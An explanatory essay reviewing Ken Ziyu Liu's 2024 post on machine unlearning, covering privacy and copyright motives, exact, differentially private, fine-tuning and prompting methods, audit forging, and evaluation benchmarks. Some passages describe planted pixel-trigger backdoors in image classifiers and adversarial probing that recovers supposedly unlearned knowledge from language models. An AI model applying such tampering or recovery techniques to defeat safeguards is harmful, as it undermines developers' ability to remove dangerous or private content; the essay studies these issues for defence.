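# Ken Ziyu Liu's "Machine Unlearning in 2024": its arguments, reception and influence

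## The post and the two reasons it gives for unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data or knowledge had not been part of its training. Researchers first studied it mainly so that people could withdraw their personal data. By 2024 the term also covered attempts to remove copyrighted books, toxic text and instructions for making weapons from language models, and it was no longer obvious that these were all the same problem.

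Ken Ziyu Liu, a computer science PhD student at Stanford, published *Machine Unlearning in 2024* as a long blog post in May 2024. His blog already had a post on privacy in federated learning, a way for several institutions to train models together without pooling their data. He calls the unlearning piece an "educational and position post" for a general machine learning audience. It surveys the methods, which he sorts into five forms ranging from provable deletion to prompting, and gives his opinions on what they are good for. On 13 May he revised it after detailed comments from Eleni Triantafillou, a researcher at Google DeepMind, mostly on his account of a 2023 unlearning competition and on the clarity of his passages about empirical methods and evaluation.

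### Why a model is harder to edit than a database

A company can find and erase a customer's row in a database, but a trained model has no such row. Training goes over the examples many times and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) a little at each step, so each example has a small effect on a great many parameters. "Facts don't exist in a localized or atomized manner inside of a model," the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton told Axios for *Machine forgetting* in January 2024. Erasing the database row keeps the record out of future models, but as *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) pointed out, it does nothing about existing ones.

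*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019), one of the earlier papers Liu builds on, starts from a real case. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people, had emailed researchers to say that some participants no longer wanted their data used. By then, researchers had trained thousands of models on those records.

Suppose a hospital trains a model to diagnose a disease from the records of 1,000 patients, and one of them withdraws. Her record is the forget set, the data whose influence has to go. The other 999 records are the retain set. If the hospital threw the model away and trained a new one from scratch on those 999, it would have the retrained model, the usual standard of comparison. Ginart and colleagues put the goal in symbols. Let A(D) be the model that algorithm A produces from dataset D, and let D₋ᵢ be the dataset without record i.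 A deletion operation R has to satisfy

R(D, A(D), i) = A(D₋ᵢ),

where the equals sign means "has the same probability distribution as". The two sides need not be identical models, because training usually involves chance and two runs on the same data can come out differently.

Retraining meets this condition trivially. On this view, unlearning is difficult only because retraining takes so much computing power. Liu starts from the same standard but loosens it, saying that the unlearned model should be equivalent to the retrained one or at least behave like it.

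### From personal data to dangerous knowledge

Liu says that Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy regulation, drove the early research, and he dates the "right to be forgotten" to 2014. He conflates two events. The EU's Court of Justice established the right in a 2014 ruling, as Recording Law's *GDPR Right to Be Forgotten* explains, and the GDPR, dated 27 April 2016, codified it under the heading *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016). Some of the technical work predates both. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), which Liu co-wrote after the post, includes among the precursors of unlearning a paper by Cauwenberghs and Poggio, over two decades old, on "decremental learning" in a simple kind of classifier.

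Still, the law made the problem pressing. A person can demand erasure if, for example, they withdraw consent and the company has no other lawful basis for using the data. The company must then act "without undue delay". Liu observes that this worked well enough for structured data. Google, for instance, could remove links from its search index, but nobody drafting the rule had neural networks in mind.

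Lawyers and engineers still disagree about how far Article 17 applies to trained models. Machine learning papers commonly assume that it applies, but Bogen and colleagues caution that this reading is "still very much up for debate". CNIL, the French data protection regulator, says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) that people can exercise their rights over a model as well as over its training data, unless the model counts as anonymous. It adds that developers may take disproportionate complexity and cost into account.

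Liu describes a move from small networks trained on face images to large language models trained on paywalled, copyrighted, toxic and dangerous material, which a developer may want to erase despite having only a few examples of it. Bogen and colleagues add that the goal of unlearning changed too. An image classifier can only answer from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "dog", but a language model can write almost anything, so people began to want unlearning to control a model's outputs as well as the influence of its training data. Bogen and colleagues call these two goals removal, which eliminates the influence of training data on a model, and suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely.

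### Access revocation

Liu sorts the reasons for unlearning by motive, and the one he calls access revocation comes directly from the GDPR problem. He writes that in an ideal world, data would count as "borrowed", sometimes without permission, and its owner could have it returned. The term "access revocation" has a precedent from 2020, when Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi wrote that users "should be able to revoke access to their data".

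A revocation request comes from someone outside the company, such as a patient, an artist or a newspaper. It succeeds if the named data no longer has any influence on the model, so a model retrained without that data is a natural basis for comparison. The standard of proof is high because the person asking cannot inspect the parameters, and a model that no longer outputs the data may still contain it. Liu therefore says that revocation may require a proof of unlearning, and he warns that such a proof is not always possible. He also worries that data used in training is more like something consumed than something lent, because deep learning is so poorly understood.

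Liu groups private data and copyrighted data under this heading, but they fit together less well than he suggests. Seth Neel, who wrote the 2020 paper with two others, told Axios that for copyright it might be enough to stop a model from reproducing a text verbatim, even if a tester could still tell that the text had been in the training data. A rights holder who would accept this kind of suppression wants something quite different from a patient who withdraws consent.

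### Model correction

The other motive is model correction, which aims to improve the model's behaviour by fixing something undesirable it learned, such as a bias, an outdated fact, abusive language or knowledge useful for building a weapon. It is usually the developer who wants the change, and no individual needs to have asked for their data to be removed.

Liu would like formal guarantees for unlearning that corrects a model, but he thinks it can be useful without them because such an edit is "more of a desire than a necessity mandated by law". Developers already measure other desirable properties, such as accuracy on image classification and the toxicity of generated text, and release the model if the results are good enough. People happily deploy systems they consider "sufficiently safe". Liu therefore thinks measurement should be enough for unlearning too, and he offers WMDP, a multiple-choice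 benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, as a good example of how to measure it.

This seems right for bias or stale facts, where fixing most cases brings most of the benefit. It is less convincing for weapons, because an average test score is a poor guide to what a determined person could extract, and one success may be all that person needs. In the same Axios report, Neel and Lipton said that information with potentially catastrophic security consequences could require complete unlearning, and Lipton saw no workable method for it. The legal side of the contrast is also less firm than Liu makes it. In its announcement *AI and GDPR*, the French regulator CNIL accepted that cost or technical impossibility may sometimes justify refusing a request. The amount of proof a case needs seems to depend at least as much on the harm failure would cause as on who asked.

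For the idea of correction as a problem of its own, Liu credits Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, which had appeared that February. They consider a developer who discovers, after training, that someone tampered with part of the data, and who can identify only some of the bad examples. They list three differences from privacy-driven unlearning:

- Deleting sound but private data typically makes a model worse. Deleting corrupt data should make it better on the inputs the corruption affected.
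- Nobody needs to keep the corrupt data secret, so privacy guarantees, and the accuracy they cost, are beside the point.
- The retrained model stops being the ideal. Suppose an attacker plants 500 poisoned images and the developer finds 400. Retraining on everything else means training again on the remaining 100.

Goel and colleagues tested the last point with two kinds of tampering on image classifiers. In one, they whitened a few corner pixels in some training images and relabelled those images, so that the model would misclassify any image with those white pixels. In the other, they swapped labels between two classes, such as cats and dogs. Retraining without the identified examples did not undo the damage, even when just 1% of the training data had been tampered with and 80% of the manipulated examples had been identified. One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the effect of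 the pixel trigger with only 10% identified, but it considerably reduced overall accuracy and failed completely on the swapped labels. Partial knowledge can therefore sometimes be enough, but no method they tried handled both kinds of tampering. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still treats corrective unlearning as a separate setting for this reason, and reports that existing methods degrade rapidly once the identified share drops below 80%.

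These results fit poorly with Liu's opening definition, which measures all unlearning against a retrained model. That standard suits access revocation but can be the wrong target for correction.

Liu's category of model correction is also broader than the one he borrowed from Goel and colleagues, who deal with corrupt data and want accuracy on the affected inputs to rise. Liu includes correct data that a developer wants a model to forget, such as a virology paper. In that case, the developer wants accuracy on the subject to fall. Neither case requires strict proof of unlearning, but they have little else in common.

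### Three ways to avoid unlearning

Because revocation requests are so demanding, Liu discusses ways to meet or prevent them without editing a trained model.

Many providers already retrain their base models periodically to keep them current. In Liu's example, OpenAI could collect deletion requests and satisfy them all in a yearly run, or on whatever schedule the "undue delay" requirement permits. Legislators could require such runs, set economically feasible deadlines, and make model owners bear the cost. Elsewhere in the post, Liu acknowledges that retraining can be expensive and that finding the data to remove is laborious, giving the example of searching a trillion tokens of text for every Harry Potter reference.

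*Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights*, published by the French regulator CNIL in July 2024, also allowed developers to retrain periodically and handle several requests at once. The final version kept this provision, according to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*. But the 2024 text gave companies one month to respond to a request, extendable by two, so retraining once a year would be too infrequent. CNIL has since said it may allow flexible timelines.

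It is unclear whether companies would handle removal requests through regular retraining. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarises a July 2025 meeting of data protection regulators and four academic researchers, including Liu. Experts there warned that removing a lot of data at once could damage a model in unexpected places. They also expected that, as model families mature, developers might update an existing base model instead of training a new one, so there would be no regular retraining in which to handle the requests.

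Liu suggests that data owners might not want to request unlearning if a data market compensated them properly. He compares this to Bob eating Alice's cheesecake. Alice would much rather Bob paid her, or gave her something equivalent, than vomited it up. In a footnote, Liu concedes that the analogy misses some nuances, since Bob may have already digested the cake and have nothing to vomit up.

The bigger limit of payment is that data may not be fungible, which Liu mentions in passing with the example of a person's chat history. Payment satisfies an author who wants a share of the proceeds, but it does much less for someone who wants a private conversation deleted.

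**Retrieval.** The remaining option is not to train on contested data. The developer keeps it in an external store, the system looks up relevant passages when a user asks a question, and deletion means removing an entry. Ginart and colleagues noted in 2019 that deletion is trivial for methods that put off computation until someone asks a question. For language models, Liu cites *SILO Language Models* (2023), in which Min and colleagues trained a model only on permissively licensed text and gave it an unrestricted datastore to consult. The datastore greatly narrowed, and in some cases closed, the gap in text prediction between this model and one trained without restrictions.

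Liu has several reservations. Paraphrases and quotations of the protected text will remain in the training data, and finding them all is hard. Some of what developers teach a model, such as a preference for concise answers, cannot be looked up in a document. Text given to the model along with a question may also be easier for a user to extract. If too much material goes into the store, the base model may no longer be very useful. The case for using a store to make data deletable is still good, however. CNIL's 2026 guidance lists a connected knowledge base among the special cases in which exercising data rights is technically possible.

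### Copyright

Liu says that he is no legal expert and is unsure whether unlearning is the right remedy for copyright violations. He tentatively thinks that provable, exact unlearning would be necessary and "possibly sufficient", while approximate methods, which carry no guarantee and which an attacker might undo, are "certainly insufficient and likely unnecessary". They may be unnecessary because of fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of protected work depending on their purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on its value. If training is fair use, nobody has to unlearn anything. If it isn't, a company such as OpenAI, which the New York Times sued in 2023, may still do better to invest in filters and other guardrails that stop a model from reciting articles. Liu thought companies were already doing this. He adds that a provider could indemnify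 its users against infringement claims while they wait for the next retraining, or pay rights holders according to how much their data contributed. Exact deletion appeals to him, but he thinks legally binding audits would have to come first.

"Possibly sufficient" now looks too optimistic. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained entirely on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed studio images of Mickey Mouse, but it does include people's holiday photographs from places like Disney World, and from those the model can produce images that a court might well judge substantially similar to the character. A developer could therefore delete every infringing copy, retrain from scratch, prove it, and still have a model that infringes. Deleting more widely would also remove parody and other lawful uses.

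Filters are imperfect too, since no program can determine what a court would call substantially similar, and a filter must recognise Spiderman to block him. Liu's guess about practice has held up better. According to Gray and Smith, the experts at the 2025 roundtable agreed that developers were not yet routinely using exact or approximate unlearning, and that most were relying on suppression filters.

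## Five forms of unlearning, from provable deletion to prompting

Liu describes five forms of unlearning. Exact unlearning guarantees deletion, and differential privacy gives a statistical guarantee. Two kinds of fine-tuning give no guarantee, and prompting does not change the model's parameters.

### Exact unlearning

Retraining from scratch is the simplest exact method, so the research problem is how to retrain less. The best-known answer is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated), which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Machine Unlearning*. It works as follows:

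1. Before training, the developer splits the data at random into N parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each.
2. To make a prediction, the system runs all N models and takes a majority vote.
3. When someone withdraws a record, the developer deletes it from its shard and retrains that one model.

The developer can also feed each shard to its model in slices and save the parameters before adding each slice. Retraining then starts from the last save before the record's slice was added, which makes retraining up to 1.5 times faster on average.

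One deletion therefore costs about 1/N of a full retraining, but the saving shrinks when requests arrive in batches. A given shard escapes one random request with probability 1 − 1/N and escapes k of them with probability (1 − 1/N)ᵏ, so the expected number of shards to retrain is

N(1 − (1 − 1/N)ᵏ).

If 10 deletion requests fall at random across 10 shards, the developer has to retrain an average of 10 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or about 6.5 shards. With 30 requests the average is about 9.6, and the developer might as well retrain everything. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that the benefit of sharding disappears at around three requests per shard.

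More shards would help, but each model would learn from less data. On two simple datasets of shopping records and house numbers, 20 shards made unlearning 4.63 and 2.45 times faster and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, unlearning was only 1.36 times faster, and the share of images with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model pretrained on public images greatly reduces such losses, but the shards no longer cover the pretraining data.

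Liu likes exact unlearning because "the algorithm is the proof". By design, the deleted record was never used to train the other models. He notes in a footnote that many deletions could leave the shards unbalanced in a way that a fresh split would not be, but he considers this too subtle to matter in practice. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) identifies a more serious gap. SISA's guarantee assumes that deletion requests don't depend on the published model, and someone who asks for deletion after seeing their own details in the model's output breaks that assumption.

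Sharding is harder to apply to large language models, because they benefit from training one model on as much data as possible. Liu wondered whether new ways of merging separately trained models might make sharding viable, but so far they have not. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) judge SISA-style methods rarely practical for modern language models, because they need special training pipelines and much more storage. These methods also can't help a developer who has already trained a model in the ordinary way.

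### Differential privacy

If a model would come out almost the same with or without your record, there is arguably nothing to unlearn. Differential privacy makes this precise. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

Pr[A(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean more privacy. If both are zero, the record makes no difference. If ε is 2, including the record can raise an outcome's probability to at most e² ≈ 7.4 times what it would be without the record, plus δ.

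The standard way to train such a model is DP-SGD, from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). Ordinary training computes a gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters, averaged over a batch of examples. DP-SGD computes a gradient g for each example separately and replaces it with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), so that none is longer than a chosen limit C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. The algorithm then adds random noise Z. In essentially the notation of *Adversary Instantiation* (2021), each step is

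θ ← θ − η( (1/|B|) Σ clip(∇ℓ(θ, x)) + Z ),

where θ stands for the parameters, η for the step size, ℓ for the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts) and B for the batch. The noise hides any one example's contribution, and a running account tracks the privacy lost over all the steps.

Bourtoule and colleagues deny that differential privacy is unlearning, because the bound on a record's influence is never zero, and if it were, the model could not learn anything. Liu accepts a looser standard, under which the unlearned and retrained models need only be statistically close. The stricter view seems right for a patient who withdraws consent, because under differential privacy she already had the same protection as everyone else and her request changes nothing.

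Liu gives several reasons why differential privacy suits large models poorly. Many of the unlearning results assume convex losses, where training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, but neural networks have non-convex losses. Computing a separate gradient for every example takes a lot of memory. The guarantee also weakens as requests accumulate, at best with the square root of their number, so 100 requests loosen it at least tenfold. The added noise reduces accuracy, sometimes more for some groups than for others, and nobody has settled how small ε has to be. Liu considers private fine-tuning feasible but private pretraining much less so.

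Google has since pretrained a small language model privately. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes the model, which has 1 billion parameters and an ε of at most 2. To keep the noise tolerable, each training step averaged over about 518,000 stretches of text. Tests detected no memorised training text in the model, but found some in every non-private model in the same family. However, VaultGemma answered only 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, against 40% for the similarly sized Gemma 3. Some of that gap comes from Gemma 3's newer training recipe, but *VaultGemma* itself puts private training about five years behind non-private training.

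The guarantee also covers only a single stretch of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). Repeated stretches count separately, so a news story that appears on 50 websites gets much weaker protection than one that appears once.

### Forging, and why audits are hard

An auditor cannot verify a company's claim to have deleted someone's data by inspecting the finished model alone. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed this in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, because different datasets can produce the same model. Liu's simplest example is a line fitted to points that all lie exactly on it. Removing one point leaves the line unchanged, so nobody can tell from the line whether that point was in the data.

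The auditor could instead ask for the training log, which lists the saved parameters and the batch of examples for each step, and rerun the steps. But the company could replace each batch that contains your record with other examples that have nearly the same average gradient. The log would then pass the auditor's check and omit your record, even though the company had not changed any of the model's parameters. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that a company can credibly claim only that it ran a particular algorithm, and only under outside scrutiny.

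SISA's algorithm is therefore its own proof only for the developer who ran it, and an outsider still needs evidence that the developer ran it. Liu accepts that even exact unlearning may be impossible to audit from the parameters alone, and he advises policymakers to consider whether a future right to be forgotten would be enforceable.

Forging a log now looks harder than it did in 2021. Rerunning a training step gives slightly different results because of hardware and software. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing forgeries leave larger errors than this, often by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor can easily spot them. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit, Hui and Saab, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the examples that could replace a given one make up a vanishingly small share of all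 possible data. A forger would probably need strange-looking examples, which statistical tests could flag.

These results help only an auditor with access to the log. Cryptographic schemes such as *zkUnlearner* (2025) aim to let a company prove, without revealing its data, that it unlearned, but the survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) warns that cryptographic methods need a lot of computing power. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that they also work best when the developer plans for them before training.

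### Fine-tuning on known examples

Empirical unlearning starts from the finished model and trains it a little more, in the hope that it will end up behaving like the retrained model. The developer needs the forget set F and usually some of the retain set R. *TOFU* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of invented authors for language models to forget, sets out three common objectives. In simplified form, the developer minimises one of these:

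- **Gradient ascent:** −(1/|F|) Σ_F ℓ(x; θ). This is training in reverse, making the model worse at predicting the forget set.
- **Ascent with retain-set descent:** (1/|R|) Σ_R ℓ(x; θ) − (1/|F|) Σ_F ℓ(x; θ). Ordinary training on the retain set is meant to protect everything else.
- **Ascent with a KL penalty:** (1/|R|) Σ_R KL(p₀(x) ‖ p_θ(x)) − (1/|F|) Σ_F ℓ(x; θ). KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so the penalty keeps the new model's predictions p_θ close to the original predictions p₀ on the retain set.

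Entrants in a 2023 NeurIPS competition also added noise to the parameters, reset some layers or trained on random labels. Liu says most empirical methods for large models are heuristics of this kind. They are popular because they are fast and easy to implement, and they often have visible effects.

Under ascent, the loss on the forget set can keep rising, and the objective doesn't specify when to stop. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025), which cites Liu's post in connection with copyright, found a deeper weakness. It compared 100 image classifiers unlearned by ascent, with and without retain-set descent, to 100 retrained ones. Most runs either barely changed the model or wrecked it. When the forget set was just ten random images, some runs did pass close to the retrained models, but finding them meant using those retrained models to choose the step size and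 stopping point.

The underlying problem is that the forget and retain sets resemble each other. If F is a random sample of the training data, a retrained model should do about as well on F as on new data. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show that the probability that the two accuracies differ by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2|F|ε²). For 1,000 forgotten images and a gap of five percentage points, that is about 1.3%. A retrained classifier that gets 90% of new images right will therefore get roughly 90% of the forgotten ones right too, and an unlearning method that pushes accuracy on the forgotten images below that level moves the model away from the retrained one it is supposed to match.

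A toy example shows how the damage happens. Four positive examples sit at the same point, and the developer has to forget two of them. Ascent on those two cancels out descent on the other two, so the model trains as if all four had been removed. It then misclassifies both retained examples, which retraining would have classified correctly. Further training on the retain set does not always repair this. A proof for a simple logistic regression also shows that, for a range of forget-set sizes, descent-ascent moves away from the retrained solution from the start, so leaving the model unchanged would be better.

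These experiments and proofs do not cover language models, but ascent does badly there too. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) tests methods on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B for forgetting 5% of TOFU's authors. Ascent with a KL penalty scored 36% for remaining usefulness and 0% for forgetting. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) replaces plain ascent with an objective that makes the model less likely to give the forgotten answers and slows its collapse. With the same penalty, this method scored about 60% on both measures, and the 2026 paper's own method scored 72% and 74%. The failure of ascent therefore doesn't rule out fine-tuning as a whole, though none of these methods comes with a guarantee.

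### Knowledge unlearning

Often there is no list of examples to forget. Liu's 2024 post gives the example of the fact "Biden is the US president", which appeared in news articles, books, text messages and the post itself. A developer who wants to remove it has to decide which texts and facts the request covers. Removing one fact may also entail removing others, and Liu asks whether unlearning Joe Biden means unlearning the colour of his cat. If the model should no longer describe Biden as a politician, the developer has to choose what replaces that description, because there is no retrained model to use as a reference.

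Entailment also works in the other direction, because the remaining facts may let a model reconstruct a deleted one. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), a model has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning "superficial" if the remaining facts still imply the deleted one. Deep unlearning has to remove enough of those supporting facts to block the inference, and preferably no more. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that popular benchmarks, including TOFU, still do not account for this kind of reconstruction.

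Liu's New York Times example shows that the reason for unlearning is separate from how precisely someone can specify what to remove. The newspaper's request is for access revocation. It can list its own articles but not every quotation, paraphrase and summary of them in the training data, so even exact deletion of the listed articles would leave those behind. By contrast, a developer who discovers one batch of mislabelled scans wants to correct the model and has a complete list of what to remove.

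The newspaper's case is awkward because Liu most wants proof of unlearning for revocation, but nobody can prove the removal of something they cannot define. He concludes that unlearning pretraining data from large models is "perhaps necessarily empirical", and adds that empirical unlearning can itself be unlearned.

Developers usually create the missing list themselves. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that researchers typically turn a request about a person or a book into a set of sample texts and fine-tune on those. For example, in a well-known experiment on Harry Potter, researchers used GPT-4 to help write alternative continuations. Another approach is to fine-tune a copy of the model on the unwanted behaviour, then subtract the resulting change in parameters from the original. In both approaches, the choice of examples largely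 determines the scope of the unlearning.

Liu expects some knowledge to be much harder to remove than other knowledge. He puts car accidents in Palo Alto at the easy end, Biden's presidency in the middle and "the sun rises every day" at the hard end. The more fundamental a fact is, the more other facts depend on it, and removing a sufficiently fundamental one would leave the model contradicting itself. He is less sure how an example's position in training affects its removal. A late example might be easy to remove because the model has changed little since, or hard because the model has had less time to forget it naturally.

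Later experiments support part of this. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) reports that facts appearing more often in the pretraining data were harder to unlearn, both in small GPT-2 models trained on fake biographies and in OLMo-7B, a larger model trained on real text. But a frequent fact need not have many connections. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) measured connections more directly and found that, before any unlearning, models recalled the more entangled facts more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Because well-connected facts thus tend to be well learned, it is hard to tell which property makes them resist removal. Liu's stronger suggestion, that some requests are impossible to satisfy, remains open.

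### Asking the model to pretend

The last form, prompting, needs no training. A developer can instruct a capable model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter. This works best for famous subjects, because a model has to know a subject well to avoid it convincingly. It could be risky for an obscure person's home address, since the instruction would have to contain the address and the model might then reveal it.

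The developer can also prompt the model with falsely labelled examples of what it should forget and correctly labelled examples of what it should retain, and rely on it to follow the pattern. Liu thinks this might work for a fact such as the capital of France, but probably not for toxic language, which can take too many forms. He imagines a closed system in which one model routes each question to a second that is good at pretending to have forgotten, and a third edits the reply.

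None of this proves that anything has been removed, but Liu points out that fine-tuning doesn't either, and suggests that the two are "perhaps not fundamentally different". He suggests comparing them by how well they steer the model and how easily an attacker can undo them. In 2024 he guessed that fine-tuning did better on both, though he thought better models and defences could change that. He also observes that people who claim to have unlearned something usually still know it and have decided not to use it.

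Lizzo and Heck distinguish prompting more sharply from other kinds of unlearning, because it leaves the knowledge encoded in the model. Yet they also report that further training can bring back knowledge after other kinds of unlearning, which supports Liu's view that the difference is one of degree. The difference also depends on who holds the parameters. Users of a hosted chatbot cannot delete its hidden instructions, but anyone who downloads a model can run it without them. The effects of fine-tuning, by contrast, are part of the downloaded model. In either case, prompting does not remove the record of a patient who wants it out of the model.

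Research on language models has concentrated on fine-tuning. Qiu and colleagues reviewed more than 180 papers and found that the main approach is to adjust a trained model's parameters, using either listed or constructed examples. SISA-style methods are now used mostly for further training an existing base model.

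## Why it is hard to tell whether unlearning worked

Liu calls evaluation one of the "biggest broken things about unlearning". He judges a method by three criteria. Efficiency is its speed compared with retraining. Model utility is how well the model still performs on the retain set and on unrelated tasks. Forgetting quality is how thoroughly the method removes the forget set's influence and how quickly the model can relearn the forget set.

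Efficiency and utility are fairly easy to measure, because developers already track speed and accuracy in ordinary training. Forgetting quality is harder to measure, except in exact unlearning, where the developer knows that the data never reached the retrained parts. For other methods, a tester could check that the model does no better than chance on the forgotten examples, that it gives forgotten text a low probability, or that a membership inference attack (an attempt to work out from a model whether an example was in its training data) no longer succeeds. Liu objects that testers may not know how a model that had never seen the data would do on these tests.

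### The wrong target and the missing comparison

An unlearned model can do too badly on forgotten examples, as the experiments with gradient ascent showed. Liu's reason is that these examples may closely resemble ones in the retain set. If two patients have nearly identical scans and the same diagnosis, and one of them withdraws, a retrained model will probably still diagnose her scan correctly because it learned from the other one. An unlearned model that failed on her scan could even reveal that her data had been removed, since there is no other obvious reason for a model that does well on every similar scan to get hers wrong.

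The size of this effect is known in one case, the 2023 NeurIPS competition, where the task was to unlearn faces. Models retrained without the forgotten faces still put 85.6% of them in the right age group. Random guessing among the ten groups would score 10%, so a method that reduced accuracy to chance would have missed the target, the retrained models' accuracy, by about 75 points. Finding that target required retraining. The original model's 96.4% accuracy on the ordinary test set could not be used instead, because the forgotten faces came from only two of the ten age groups.

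For a large language model, nobody can do that retraining. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls it computationally infeasible, and Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, add that the training data is often inaccessible too. Liu thinks the problem goes deeper than cost:

1. For some data, there is unlikely to be any model that never saw it. Liu's example is a language model that has never seen Wikipedia articles.
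2. Even with a precise forget set, retraining could produce models that behave differently. A classifier retrained without certain images might generalise to them correctly, spread its guesses evenly, or be confidently wrong.
3. A score for similarity to "the" retrained model therefore depends on which one the tester picked, often without noticing, through the choice of training algorithm.

This argument is strongest for knowledge unlearning, where nobody can say which texts to leave out when retraining the model. It is weaker when a developer has a list of the examples to unlearn and the original training recipe. The obvious comparison is then a model retrained with that recipe on the retain set, and the tester can account for chance differences between runs by comparing many of them.

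### The NeurIPS 2023 challenge

The competition took this approach. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,121 teams took part between September and November 2023. The organisers trained a small image classifier to estimate people's ages from their faces. The forget set consisted of photographs of selected people and made up about 2% of the training data. Entrants wrote unlearning algorithms without seeing the data. The organisers ran each algorithm 512 times on the original model and compared the results with 512 models retrained without the forget set.

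For each forgotten face, they looked at how confident every model was in the correct age group, and searched for the cut-off that best separated unlearned models from retrained ones. They then computed

ε = max{ ln((1 − δ − FPR)/FNR), ln((1 − δ − FNR)/FPR) },

where FPR is the share of unlearned models that the cut-off mistakes for retrained ones, FNR is the share of mistakes in the other direction, and δ is a small constant. If the cut-off is wrong half the time in both directions, ε is about 0 and the two groups look the same. If it is wrong only 10% of the time, ε is about ln 9, or 2.2. Each further 0.5 of ε halves the points for that face, so a face with an ε of 2.2 earns a sixteenth of the points of one with an ε below 0.5. The final score is the average over all the forgotten faces, multiplied by the unlearned models' accuracy relative to the retrained models', once for the retain set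 and once for the test set.

Liu gives scores of about 0.19 for retraining, 0.12 for the winner and 0.06 for the baseline. He describes the baseline as gradient ascent on the forget set, but according to Triantafillou and colleagues it was fine-tuning on the retain set, in the hope that the model would forget the rest. The low score for retraining looks odd because retrained models are the standard. This is probably because the test uses the same models to set the best cut-off for each face and to compute the score, so even two batches of retrained models appear somewhat different.

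In a footnote, Liu criticises the organisers for starting all 512 runs from a single original model, since that model might have been unusual. The organisers later checked this with fresh original models and found that using only one had underestimated a leading entry, Fanchuan. The more careful versions of the test produced very similar rankings.

They also compared their score with the most common measure in the literature, the gap between the unlearned and retrained models' accuracy on the forget set. Several methods with similar gaps had very different scores. Matching the retrained model's average accuracy is therefore not enough, because the two models can still treat individual faces quite differently.

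This is probably the most rigorous test in the field, but it takes far too much computing to use on large models. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that if checking an approximate method takes much more computing than retraining, there is no point in using the method. A developer could check a method once and then trust it on new data only if its performance carried over. On a second dataset, with little or no retuning, only some of the leading entries still beat older methods.

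### Forgetting Harry Potter

The evaluation of unlearning was much less rigorous for language models. Liu calls it "more of an art than science", citing the attempt to make a model forget Harry Potter.

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, worked with Meta's Llama-2-7B, which had taken over 184,000 hours of GPU time to pretrain. Their unlearning took about one. They needed to know what a model that had never read the books would predict as the next word, and estimated it in two ways. First, they trained a copy of the model further on the books and noted which words became more likely. Writing v for the scores a model gives to each possible next word, they computed

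v_generic = v_baseline − α · max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline),

with α set to 5, which pushes down any word that the extra training had pushed up. Second, they had GPT-4 help build a dictionary of about 1,500 terms with bland replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch", and recorded the original model's predictions on the translated text. They combined the two estimates and fine-tuned the model to make those predictions on the original text.

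To test the result, they gave the model 300 prompts about the books and scored how much familiarity its continuations revealed. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on general benchmarks dropped only slightly. They found a few leaks, such as the model including "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools. They also warned that their test could miss knowledge that more adversarial methods would find, and released the model so that others could look for it.

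*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports a 77% drop in the unlearned model's familiarity with the material it was meant to forget. The drop carried over to Spanish and Russian, although the original model was poor in both languages. (In other experiments that Qiu and colleagues review, unlearning in one language did not necessarily transfer to others.) But the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia questions, and nearly as well on questions with two options. Simple classifiers trained on its internal activations could also pick out the right answers to easy questions as accurately as before unlearning. The model had also become less familiar with English mythology, which was not an unlearning target.

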